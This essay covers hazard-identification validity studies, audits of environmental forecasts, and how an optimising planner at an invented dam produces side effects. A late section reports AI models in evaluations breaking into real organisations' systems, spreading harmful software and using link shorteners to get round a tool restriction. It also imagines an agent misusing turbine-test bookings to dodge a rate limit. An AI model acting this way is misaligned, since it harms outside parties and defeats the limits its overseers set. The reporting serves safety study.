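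The number of potential impacts varied widely, but the number assessors finally judged significant was low everywhere, with a median of two for a project's own impacts and zero for cumulative ones. At the time of the study, authorities had approved 78 percent of the projects and rejected 4 percent, and the rest were still under consideration.

Singh and colleagues offer two explanations for the low count of significant harms. The assessment process may discourage or stop harmful projects early, so that mostly benign ones reach a judgement of significance, or the methods may be biased against finding significant harm. The count fits either explanation, so they looked at how the assessors had reached their conclusions.

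In about 13 of the 68 statements (19 percent), the assessors judged significance both before and after mitigation. These statements contained 447 significant impacts with some mitigation attached. After taking the mitigation into account, the assessors declared 425 of them insignificant, leaving 22. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 68 statements assessed both how effective the mitigation would be and how uncertain that was, so it is unclear whether excellent mitigation explains the drop. Some proposals were so vague, with phrases such as "where feasible", that readers could not tell whether anyone would carry them out.

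In 69 percent of the statements, the assessors did not clearly describe how they had defined significance, and the other 31 percent often used ambiguous terms. About half used numerical thresholds for some impacts, often without explaining the choice of number. In every statement, the assessors based most or all of the findings on professional judgement. Affected people shaped the findings directly only in New Zealand, where Māori groups identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them in five statements.

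An assessment could also miss an effect by covering too short a period. Nine of the statements were for mines that might leak acidic water, and such leaks can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of these assessments stopped within four years of closure, and only one covered a period comparable to that in the published evidence.

These findings make the second explanation plausible for at least part of the result. They don't rule out the first, because Singh and colleagues studied the documents, not the finished projects, and so could not tell how many of the 425 impacts the mitigation prevented.

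### Effects that nobody can undo

HSE asks for stricter precautions when the harm could be irreversible and the uncertainty is large. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave an economic argument for such caution that applies even to people who aren't averse to risk. An irreversible decision prevents people from changing course when they learn more.

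Suppose the hypothetical dam will close in two years, and lifting the rate limit would earn about $30 million a year until then. Even one year of fast changes would wipe out a local fish population. Biologists think there is a 30 percent chance that the population is a separate species, whose survival would be worth $150 million, and a 70 percent chance that it is an ordinary stock worth nothing extra. A one-year study would settle the question.

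- Lifting the limit now earns $60 million.
- Keeping it for both years preserves an expected value of 0.3 × 150 = $45 million.
- Keeping it for one year and then deciding is worth 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 30 = $66 million, because the owner would save the fish if they turned out to be valuable and otherwise earn the second year's $30 million.

The third choice is worth $6 million more than lifting the limit at once, even though it gives up the first year's extra revenue. An analyst who compared only the first two choices would lift the limit at once.

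In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) defines option value as what the information adds for someone who has kept the choice open. Here that is $66 million minus the $45 million from the best plan without the study, or $21 million. Fisher proves that this value is never negative, since people can always ignore what they learn. It can still be too small to justify waiting. If lifting the limit earned $50 million a year, acting at once would bring in $100 million and waiting only $80 million.

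The argument for waiting also depends on learning. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Without a useful study, the dam's owner would be choosing between $60 million and $45 million, and option value would give no reason to wait. People may have other reasons to protect a species, but those concern how much the species is worth.

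Precaution can also cause harm, some of it irreversible. OECD gives the example of delaying climate policy, which avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. At the dam, keeping the rate limit might make a gas-fired station run longer at the evening peak, and its emissions would stay in the atmosphere. HSE warns that planning for the worst case can systematically overestimate risks and lead to disproportionate costs. It also notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more.

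There is little evidence on the size of option value. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forest's value. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the chance to wait and learn was worth more than 75 percent of what they would pay for cleaner water. These results don't support a standard surcharge for irreversible effects, and a designer who gives a planner an impact penalty would have the same trouble choosing the penalty's weight.

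Switching off a dam's planner would restore the old release pattern within a day, but it would not repair a slumped bank or bring back a fish population that had died out. Option value, the benefit of keeping future choices open, therefore gives the dam's owner a reason to find out which effects would outlast the planner before letting it use the full range of flows.

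## How often the predictions have proved right

The dam's owner can rank only the hazards that someone has listed, and can weigh the harm to the fish only if the forecast of its size is roughly right. Researchers have occasionally tested both the listing and the forecasting. Some took real accidents and checked whether a hazard analysis would have found the causes. Others checked whether assessors' forecasts for finished projects had come true. Many of these studies are decades old, and some of the people comparing methods had a stake in one of the methods.

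### Finding the causes of real incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. Evaluators then judged which of the contributing causes a plant-wide analysis would have identified using HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (a search for mistakes people could make in a task) or the management oversight and risk tree (a ready-made chart of what can go wrong in an organisation).

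The overall score was 0.55, so by this test the methods would have found just over half of the contributors. The score was 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information. The hardest contributors to find were maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the process state. The evaluators expected the methods to cover management and information mainly in general terms. At the invented dam, an analyst might write "poor communication between owner and operators" without discovering that the operators had an unwritten limit on how fast they changed the release.

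The evaluators were judging analyses that nobody had carried out. They knew what had gone wrong, and a cause is easier to spot afterwards, so 0.55 may be too high. It could also be too low if the plants' engineers had already removed the obvious hazards, because the remaining incidents would then have had unusually obscure causes. Suokas and Pyy wanted to develop a way of testing hazard analyses, so they had less reason to favour one method than its inventors would have.

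With a score of 0.55, analysts could still anticipate more than 55 percent of accidents, because an accident can have several contributors. Suppose an accident has three contributors and removing any one would prevent it. If analysts have a 0.55 chance of finding each, independently of the others, they will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.45³, or about 91 percent. At 0.33 each, the probability is still 70 percent.

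Analysts often miss several contributors to an accident for the same reason. At Shell Moerdijk, the belief that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst affected the experiments, the risk screening and the operators' expectations. Anyone who shared that belief would probably have overlooked all three problems.

Researchers can avoid some of the hindsight by following a plant from design into operation. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) examined how complete a risk analysis was during a chemical plant's construction and operation. Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) analysed a batch distillation unit at several stages of its design and construction. Four of the six authors worked for the plant's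 owner, Grindsted Products.

Repeating an analysis can reveal hazards the earlier round missed, because later drawings contain more detail and people can eventually inspect the equipment itself. Hazards that nobody notices in any round still go uncounted. A few years of operation are also too short to reveal an accident that happens once in a thousand years.

### A fire that 436 actions did not prevent

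In 2022, Jamal and colleagues published a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. Leveson, who developed STPA, calls it the most scientific and useful comparison available. Automatic controllers and people both operated the plant's carbon dioxide removal system. Before start-up, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience analysed the system, and others independently reviewed the results. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and deviations such as "no flow".

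The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The valve supplying seal gas should have closed whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, tripped, but the HAZOP team had not identified this requirement. After the fire, an STPA team analysed the same system using only information from before start-up and anticipated the fire's causes and the corrective actions. Leveson reports that its members knew nothing about the incident. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the system less well.

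According to Leveson, the researchers found that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, missing feedback, conflicts between controllers, or operators' wrong assumptions about the automation. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. This agrees with the Finnish scores, which were highest for physical equipment.

The comparison is less informative than it looks because a HAZOP of the plant had already missed something important. On the main test, STPA could only match or beat it. A fairer trial would apply both methods to many plants before anyone knew which would have an accident. It would also count the hazards that only the HAZOP team found, a number missing from Leveson's account. The STPA team could ask questions about the system, and someone who knew about the fire could have unintentionally steered the team,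 although the rules limited the answers to material from before start-up.

Leveson has a stake in STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also appears to have co-written the study. People with no connection to STPA should repeat the comparison, though neither fact shows that the result is wrong. Leveson notes that many other published comparisons may be unfair to STPA because they compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners and use very simple systems.

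### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested STPA, FMEA and fault trees on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, so that across the groups every method was paired once with every system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. Each group produced a list of safety requirements for the software.

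| Method | Average share of all listed requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The students using STPA took about a third longer than those using fault trees but listed almost twice as many requirements. The differences in the first column were statistically significant, although each average comes from only three group reports.

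Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the real requirements that a method found. But they had no independent list of real requirements and divided by the number that the groups had reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100 percent. Unless no two methods ever produced the same requirement, this suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately. If so, three identical lists would each have scored 33 percent. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest list, but not that STPA found 44 percent of the dangers.

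A longer list is still useful if its extra entries are correct, and STPA also covered the most types of requirement. But most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts may do better with any of the three methods. The researchers were not entirely neutral, because a member of their group who took part in the pilot study was developing software for STPA. However, the students in the main experiment did not know what results the researchers expected.

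### Estimating what two teams both missed

Practitioners can also have a second team look for hazards that the first missed. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compares the results of actual oil and gas HAZOPs with those of a "cold eyes" review that uses structured what-if questions. It warns that companies often treat hazard reviews as a formality, even though incidents show that teams do not recognise every hazard.

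The overlap between two reviews gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards at the invented dam and a second team finds 15, including 12 of the first team's. The second team therefore found 60 percent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so both missed about two.

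This estimate works only if the teams miss different things. If both start from the owner's written limits, neither may notice the fast rise in the river. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the estimated number of missing items would be close to zero.

### Why an incomplete list looks complete

In the 1970s, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. They found that both students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to omissions (*Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, reprinted 2012).

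The tree showed reasons a car might not start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, and a seventh covered all other problems. The participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the six main branches. All participants were warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

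People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had noticed the gaps | "Other" in the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
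| 26 students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only about 6. The students therefore moved about a sixth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems too harsh, although the mechanics still missed more than half.

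The experiment was about a familiar machine, and the groups of mechanics were small. It measured how people judged a finished tree rather than how a team searches for hazards, so it is most relevant to a manager or regulator who reviews someone else's analysis. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that failures to start were less likely overall.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) test three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong in which category, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. If people trust the tree too much, a reviewer should list possible causes before seeing it, but if the categories are unclear, better labels would help more.

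A regulator reviewing the dam could easily make the same mistake. A fault tree with detailed branches for gates, turbines, sensors and operators looks thorough, even if it omits the danger that the planner can pose to people while working correctly. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Thirty boxes about gate failures could therefore make the gates seem more dangerous than the planner just because of the extra detail.

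### Experts who were too sure of the size

Experts can also consider the right event but be too confident about its size. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly, and their errors were independent, the chance of this would have been 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent.

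Seven engineers and one embankment are not much evidence, but other experiments have also found that people's ranges are too narrow. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside them. An environmental assessor who predicts that the dam planner will strand between 1 and 3 percent of the young fish may therefore need a much wider range.

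### Checking environmental forecasts

Researchers can check an impact assessment by comparing its forecasts with what happened after construction. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) did this for 865 predictions about 28 British projects that had received planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents.

Only 488 of the 865 predictions (56 percent) could be checked. Of these, 383 (79 percent) were judged accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (21 percent) inaccurate. The other 377 could not be checked, mainly because there were no data, the prediction was vague, or the outcome depended on time.

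The 79 percent is encouraging, but it leaves out the unchecked predictions, which are almost half of the total. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate or nearly so is between 44 percent (383 predictions), if every unchecked one was wrong, and 88 percent, if every unchecked one was right. The unchecked predictions may well be less accurate than the others, because a specialist who understands an effect poorly is more likely to describe it vaguely.

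An American audit published in 1987 shows how much vague forecasts can inflate apparent accuracy. It covered 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 impact statements. Relatively few of the forecasts were inaccurate, but only 30 percent of the actual impacts were clearly close to what the assessors had predicted. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecasts were so vague. At the dam, the forecast "some fish may be stranded" would be correct whether three fish stranded or 30,000. A biologist's forecast of fewer than 200 stranded fish per kilometre each May could be wrong, but a decision-maker would learn much more from it.

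An Australian audit from 1991 avoided this problem by selecting only important predictions with testable numbers. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how close the predicted values were to the actual ones, so it does not conflict with the British finding that 79 percent of checkable predictions were accurate or nearly so. Accuracy averaged 53 percent where the impact was as severe as predicted or milder, but only 33 percent where it was more severe. If the accuracy of an underestimate is the predicted value divided by the actual one, 33 percent means the harm was about three times as large as predicted.

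Water pollution from mines is a particularly hard case because it can appear long after the assessment. Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* introduces a comparison of predicted and actual water quality at American hardrock mines. Its preface says that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody anywhere had made such a comparison systematically before. The accompanying summary blames "a failure of science, oversight, and good practice". Earthworks campaigns on mining, so it has a stake in that conclusion. But it lists the study's independent reviewers and publishes a spreadsheet of all the mines the researchers considered, which makes it easier to check whether they picked unusually bad cases.

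### Effects that the audits could not see

Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, but they may have missed others for lack of data. Missing data was one of the main reasons they could not check 377 predicted effects, and there would usually be even less data on an effect that nobody had thought of. If the dam's assessors never considered the insects on the riverbed, probably nobody would count them before or after the planner started, so an auditor could not detect a decline.

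An audit that only counts right and wrong answers also gives a trivial prediction as much weight as a vital one. Suppose the dam's assessors get 19 of 20 predictions right, including those about noise, traffic and dust, but wrongly predict that anglers will have time to leave the river. They would still score 95 percent. At Glen Canyon, the badly mistaken forecast of the water temperature would also count as one error, although it helps explain why the invading bass caught the managers unprepared.

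A correct warning can look like a mistake if someone acts on it. If a biologist predicts that falling water levels will kill 10 percent of the eggs, and the owner then slows the drop so that only 2 percent die, an auditor could mark the prediction inaccurate. To judge it fairly, the auditor would have to know how many eggs would have died without the change. Predictions that include the mitigation are easier to check, but a good result could come from an accurate model, effective mitigation or luck.

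Studies of accidents can also make prediction look less successful than it was. Suppose the dam's HAZOP team finds 90 of 100 hazards and the engineers remove them all. Every later accident will come from the ten hazards that the team missed. A researcher who studied only those accidents would conclude that the HAZOP had found none of the causes, although it had found 90 percent of the hazards. This is another reason for caution about the fertiliser plant, where some of the 436 actions may have prevented accidents without anyone knowing.

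The same studies provide little evidence about false alarms. Nobody knows how many of the 436 actions were unnecessary, because leaving some undone to find out would have been dangerous. A method can find more hazards just by flagging more things, which weakens any comparison based on the length of the lists. The extra flags also matter to an owner who can afford to fix only some of the items.

### How the misses apply to the dam planner

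Several of the weaknesses in these studies also appear at the invented dam. The fertiliser team examined hundreds of possible problems with the plant but missed a requirement in the automatic controls. The dam's planner also lacks a requirement, the operators' unwritten rate limit. Because people failed to pass it on, the problem is partly one of management and information, where Suokas and Pyy's score was lowest.

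The Finnish evaluators also found it hard to identify wrong diagnoses of the process state. The dam planner is an extreme case because its process model has no river. Still, the figures of 0.33 and 0.49 come from conventional plants in the 1980s, so they can't be used as the probability that analysts will miss a hazard in a planner.

Maintenance errors, the other main weakness in the Finnish study, apply less directly to automated planners, which don't do the maintenance themselves. But a planner can make a maintenance schedule inadequate by running the turbines harder than the schedule was designed for.

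The environmental audits mostly covered projects whose operation did not change every day. If a planner changes the dam's releases whenever prices change, a forecast based on last year's pattern can be wrong even if it correctly predicts how the river responds to a given release. For example, a biologist might correctly predict how many fish strand when the flow falls by 50 m³/s in an hour, but far more could strand because the planner cut the flow by 450 m³/s. An auditor would have to separate errors in predicting the river's response from errors in predicting the releases.

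Predictions about a planner are in one respect easier to check than predictions about a factory or a road, because the dam's control system can record every release. Within a year, the owner could compare thousands of hourly flow forecasts with measurements. If the owner also installed gauges downstream, an engineer could quickly test the model of the water level. The effects on fish would take longer to check, because someone would have to count eggs and young fish over several seasons, both in the affected stretch of river and in a similar one that the planner does not affect.

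## How a capable planner produces side effects

To forecast the hypothetical dam's releases, an analyst has to know why the planner's search selects one schedule over the others. A planner that keeps only the best-scoring of many plans can cause harm in several ways, even if the software has no bugs and every instrument works.

### Trading away what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains mathematically why an incomplete objective is dangerous. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, such as income, clean water and safety. More of each is always better, but limited resources prevent the world from having more of everything. The person's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the planner keeps improving those.

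If the planner settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. This would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

The person may still be better off, because the named attributes have improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also work out when optimisation must eventually push the person's total utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective names and whatever algorithm the planner uses. There are two conditions:

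- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh everything the planner gains.

The first condition usually holds if each extra unit of an attribute is worth less to the person and takes more resources to produce.

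One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective names only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.

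In their plot of this example, the total rises at first, then levels off and falls. An owner who tested such a system briefly could see a real improvement and conclude that the objective was good enough.

The model assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, which is often false. The colour of the dam's control room does not affect revenue, so the planner gains nothing by changing it. The omitted attributes most at risk are those that cost money to protect, such as the steadiness of the river at the dam.

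### What the operators' habit was worth

Each m³/s that the dam planner moves from a cheap hour to an expensive one earns another $80. A steady release of 200 m³/s earns 8 × 200 × $100 + 16 × 200 × $20 = $224,000 a day. Releasing 500 m³/s in the 8 expensive hours and 50 m³/s in the other 16 earns 8 × 500 × $100 + 16 × 50 × $20 = $416,000.

The human operators' limit of 50 m³/s an hour allows something in between. The best schedule under that limit releases 300 in the first expensive hour, climbs to 450 in the middle of the expensive period and is back at 300 in the last hour. It then falls by 50 an hour to the minimum, stays there for eight hours and climbs again in time for the next day's high prices. It earns $336,000, so breaking the habit is worth $80,000 a day. The same calculation for other limits gives these results:

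| Largest change allowed in an hour (m³/s) | Best daily revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | $224,000 |
| 25 | $288,000 |
| 50 | $336,000 |
| 100 | $376,000 |
| 150 | $392,000 |
| No limit | $416,000 |

Half of the $80,000 comes from doubling the limit to 100. Going from 150 to no limit adds only $24,000, and for that the release has to change three times as fast, by 450 m³/s in one hour. A manager might decide that this last gain was not worth the trouble. The planner's objective has no term for the rate of change, so any gain is enough. (The table assumes fixed prices, which would not hold if many dams' planners chased the same expensive hours.)

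The result matches the theorem about unnamed attributes, since 450 is the largest change the written limits permit. Those limits also keep the release from exceeding 500, which caps the damage, so the theorem's prediction of unlimited harm does not apply to the dam. An angler can still drown, though, when the release is well within the limits.

The operators could have earned the extra money too, but they didn't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) offers an explanation. It compares a machine's objective to a contract between people, since neither covers everything. According to the paper, people naturally consider whether their community would think an action wrong, and machines will need technical tools to do the same. The dam's operators would have known that drowning an angler was unacceptable even if their contracts didn't mention it.

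Designers also leave things out because they have never come across them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. The paper adds that side effects are usually hard to identify at design time if they don't stop the machine from finishing its task. The fast rise at the dam is one of these side effects, since it helps the planner do its job.

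### Plans that look better than they are

A planner chooses by predicted scores, and predictions contain errors. Suppose the dam planner compares 10 schedules that would each earn $336,000, and its revenue forecasts have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $5,000. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The planner picks the schedule with the highest forecast, so on average it overestimates that schedule's revenue by about $7,700.

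With 1,000 schedules, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or $16,200. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It occurs even if the forecasts are right on average, because the search tends to select schedules that the forecasts overrate.

The same selection can defeat a safety check. Suppose the owner adds a river model and forbids any schedule predicted to raise the water by more than 1 metre an hour. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A schedule that would really raise the water by 1.2 metres an hour passes only if the model underestimates the rise by at least 20 centimetres, which happens 2.3 percent of the time.

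That is a useful safeguard for a single schedule. But if the search tries 100 such schedules and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Schedules with faster rises also tend to earn more, so the planner will probably choose one that wrongly passed.

In practice, similar schedules share many of the same errors, so 100 schedules may amount to only a few independent tries. But shared errors can also make things worse, because if the model always underestimates fast rises, every dangerous schedule might pass. This is a real possibility at the dam, because an engineer would fit the river model to the operators' records, which contain no change faster than 50 m³/s an hour. The model would have to extrapolate to predict the effect of a jump of 450, and the most profitable schedules depend on that prediction.

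Saisubramanian and colleagues note that simulators also differ from the real environment, because people build them. A planner trained in a simulator can learn a strategy that works only because of such a difference.

One remedy is to check the chosen schedule with a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's. If the second model is equally accurate, a dangerous schedule again has only a 2.3 percent chance of passing. However, the owner must not let the planner keep submitting new schedules until one passes, because after 30 dangerous schedules, the chance that the second model has wrongly approved at least one is about 50 percent.

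### Running at the limit

A search also tends to put the installation at its limits. If the objective and the constraints are all linear, as they are for the dam, there is always a best plan at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints are met exactly. The dam's most profitable schedule sets the flow to either 500 or 50 m³/s in every hour. A milder example comes from the grid experiments by Tsybina and colleagues, where the cheapest plan put 25 buses close to their voltage limits.

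Suppose the true flow at the dam varies randomly around the setpoint, with a standard deviation of 5 m³/s. An operator who holds the flow at 450 will practically never exceed the limit of 500. A planner that holds it at 500 will exceed the limit about half the time, or four hours a day. If the engineers who set the limit assumed that the turbines would seldom reach it, they may have left too little margin for flows above it.

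Keeping a margin by lowering the maximum release costs $640 a day for each 1 m³/s, because it moves 8 m³/s-hours of water out of the expensive period. A margin of 20 m³/s would cost $12,800 a day. Unless someone makes the margin a constraint, the planner will use it up, for the same reason that it gives up a steady river flow.

Giving the planner the operators' rate limit would not make the river flow as it did under them either. A change of 50 m³/s in an hour was the extreme for the operators. In the best schedule under that limit, the release changes by exactly 50 m³/s in 16 of the 24 hours, including eight falls in a row every day. Riverbanks that could withstand an occasional fall at that rate might slump under such repeated falls. To copy the operators' behaviour more closely, the owner would also need to limit how often the release changes and how far it moves in a day.

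People use up safety margins too. At Bhopal, the company cut maintenance and switched off the refrigeration to save money. A planner at least keeps to a written margin every day, even under pressure to produce, if its model and instruments are accurate.

### Routes that nobody listed

The dam planner can only set the release, so analysts can list all of its control actions, as STPA requires. An agent built on a language model can also write programs, send messages and fill in forms, and it can combine these in ways that nobody has listed.

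Suppose the dam's owner replaces the planner with such an agent and enforces the limit of 50 m³/s an hour in the scheduling software. The plant exempts turbine tests from the limit because engineers occasionally need to run a turbine up quickly. The agent has access to the maintenance calendar, so it books a turbine test every afternoon for when the price rises. Each booking is permitted, and the water rises as fast as before. Analysts who had included only the scheduling software in their diagram would have no arrow for the calendar.

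In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported real cases in which its Claude models took routes nobody had intended. All were digital and involved no physical plant. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, and the company found a fourth in August. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a test network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which machines were part of the exercise.

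The models then broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library that programmers download from, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller study in September, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the network was real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often in its written reasoning, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

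This behaviour also occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Models have also worked around restrictions on ordinary websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where models reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a limit in the tool for fetching web pages. The use of link shorteners closely parallels the turbine tests, because the model combined a restricted tool with an unrestricted public service.

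Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish how many cases it found or how many runs it searched. We therefore can't tell from these cases how common such behaviour is.

The break-ins are weak evidence about how a model would run a power station, because the models' task was to attack computers and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also gave its models simulated software and data-engineering tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs. An agent at a plant could face a similar choice whenever a safety limit kept it from reaching its target.

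### What a better planner gets right

Greater capability should also prevent some side effects. A planner with a good model of the river can predict a dangerous rise that the present planner ignores. People can also tell it what to avoid, and it can then find a cheaper way to do so than a person would. For example, suppose the dam's owner limits increases in flow to 50 m³/s an hour, which is what the anglers need, but leaves decreases unlimited. The best schedule then climbs gradually to 500 m³/s and drops straight to 50 when the price falls. It earns $376,000, so the limit costs $40,000 a day instead of $80,000. The fast fall would still strand fish, and protecting the fish as well would bring the cost back to $80,000.

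Developers have already removed at least one side effect by giving a system better knowledge. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road because their makers had programmed them not to hit obstacles. The developers later added the information that a car can edge forward until the birds move.

It is less clear that today's language-model agents can foresee the results of their own actions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested three open models in a simulated household described in text. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model rated four possible actions. The models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often when they saw the true result of each action, but their accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points when they first wrote their own predictions.

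Some of the predictions were too optimistic. In one case, the smallest model predicted that going to a place where it already was would reveal the object it needed, so it chose that useless move over the correct one. This resembles the optimiser's curse, because overestimating an action led the model to choose it.

Over whole tasks, however, writing predictions raised one model's success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, apparently because it prompted the model to use information it already had. Predictions written by a larger model also improved the smallest model's choices by 5 points, which supports adding a second, better-informed check. The models had between 8 and 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. The experiment measured only progress on chores, while other benchmarks cover damage done along the way.

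A planner can also predict harm and still cause it if nothing in its objective or training counts against doing so. In its reasoning during one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling the model what was off limits worked, but someone first had to know that it hadn't been told.

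People can also correct the objective as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections can guarantee an improvement if the objective includes whatever currently matters most for the resources the planner uses. At the dam, that might mean the eggs in spring and the anglers in summer. The guarantee requires a planner that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. If the planner might waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

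The dam planner fails the condition on speed because an owner who reviewed its schedules once a week would be too late to protect an angler on the first afternoon.

### What grows with capability and what shrinks

Prediction errors are the most likely to shrink. A planner overrates its chosen plan in proportion to the size of these errors, but the overrating grows only slowly with the number of plans it compares. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 roughly doubles the overrating, from 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, so a model with half the error nearly cancels the increase. The benefit of the better model disappears if the wider search leads to unfamiliar plans, for which the model's errors are larger.

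The harm from omitted variables and lost margins grows as the search improves, until it finds the most profitable plan. The dam planner already earns the maximum of $416,000, so a better search could do no further damage with the same controls. In a larger system, such as a river with ten dams, a weak search might miss the most profitable and most harmful plan, which a stronger one would find.

One response is to weaken the planner's search deliberately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss limiting a system's optimising power, including the one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. At the dam, this would be an unreliable substitute for a rate limit. A planner that stopped searching once it found a schedule earning $376,000 might find the one that changes the flow by at most 100 m³/s an hour, but it might just as well find one that earns the same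 and jumps between about 81 and 437 m³/s.

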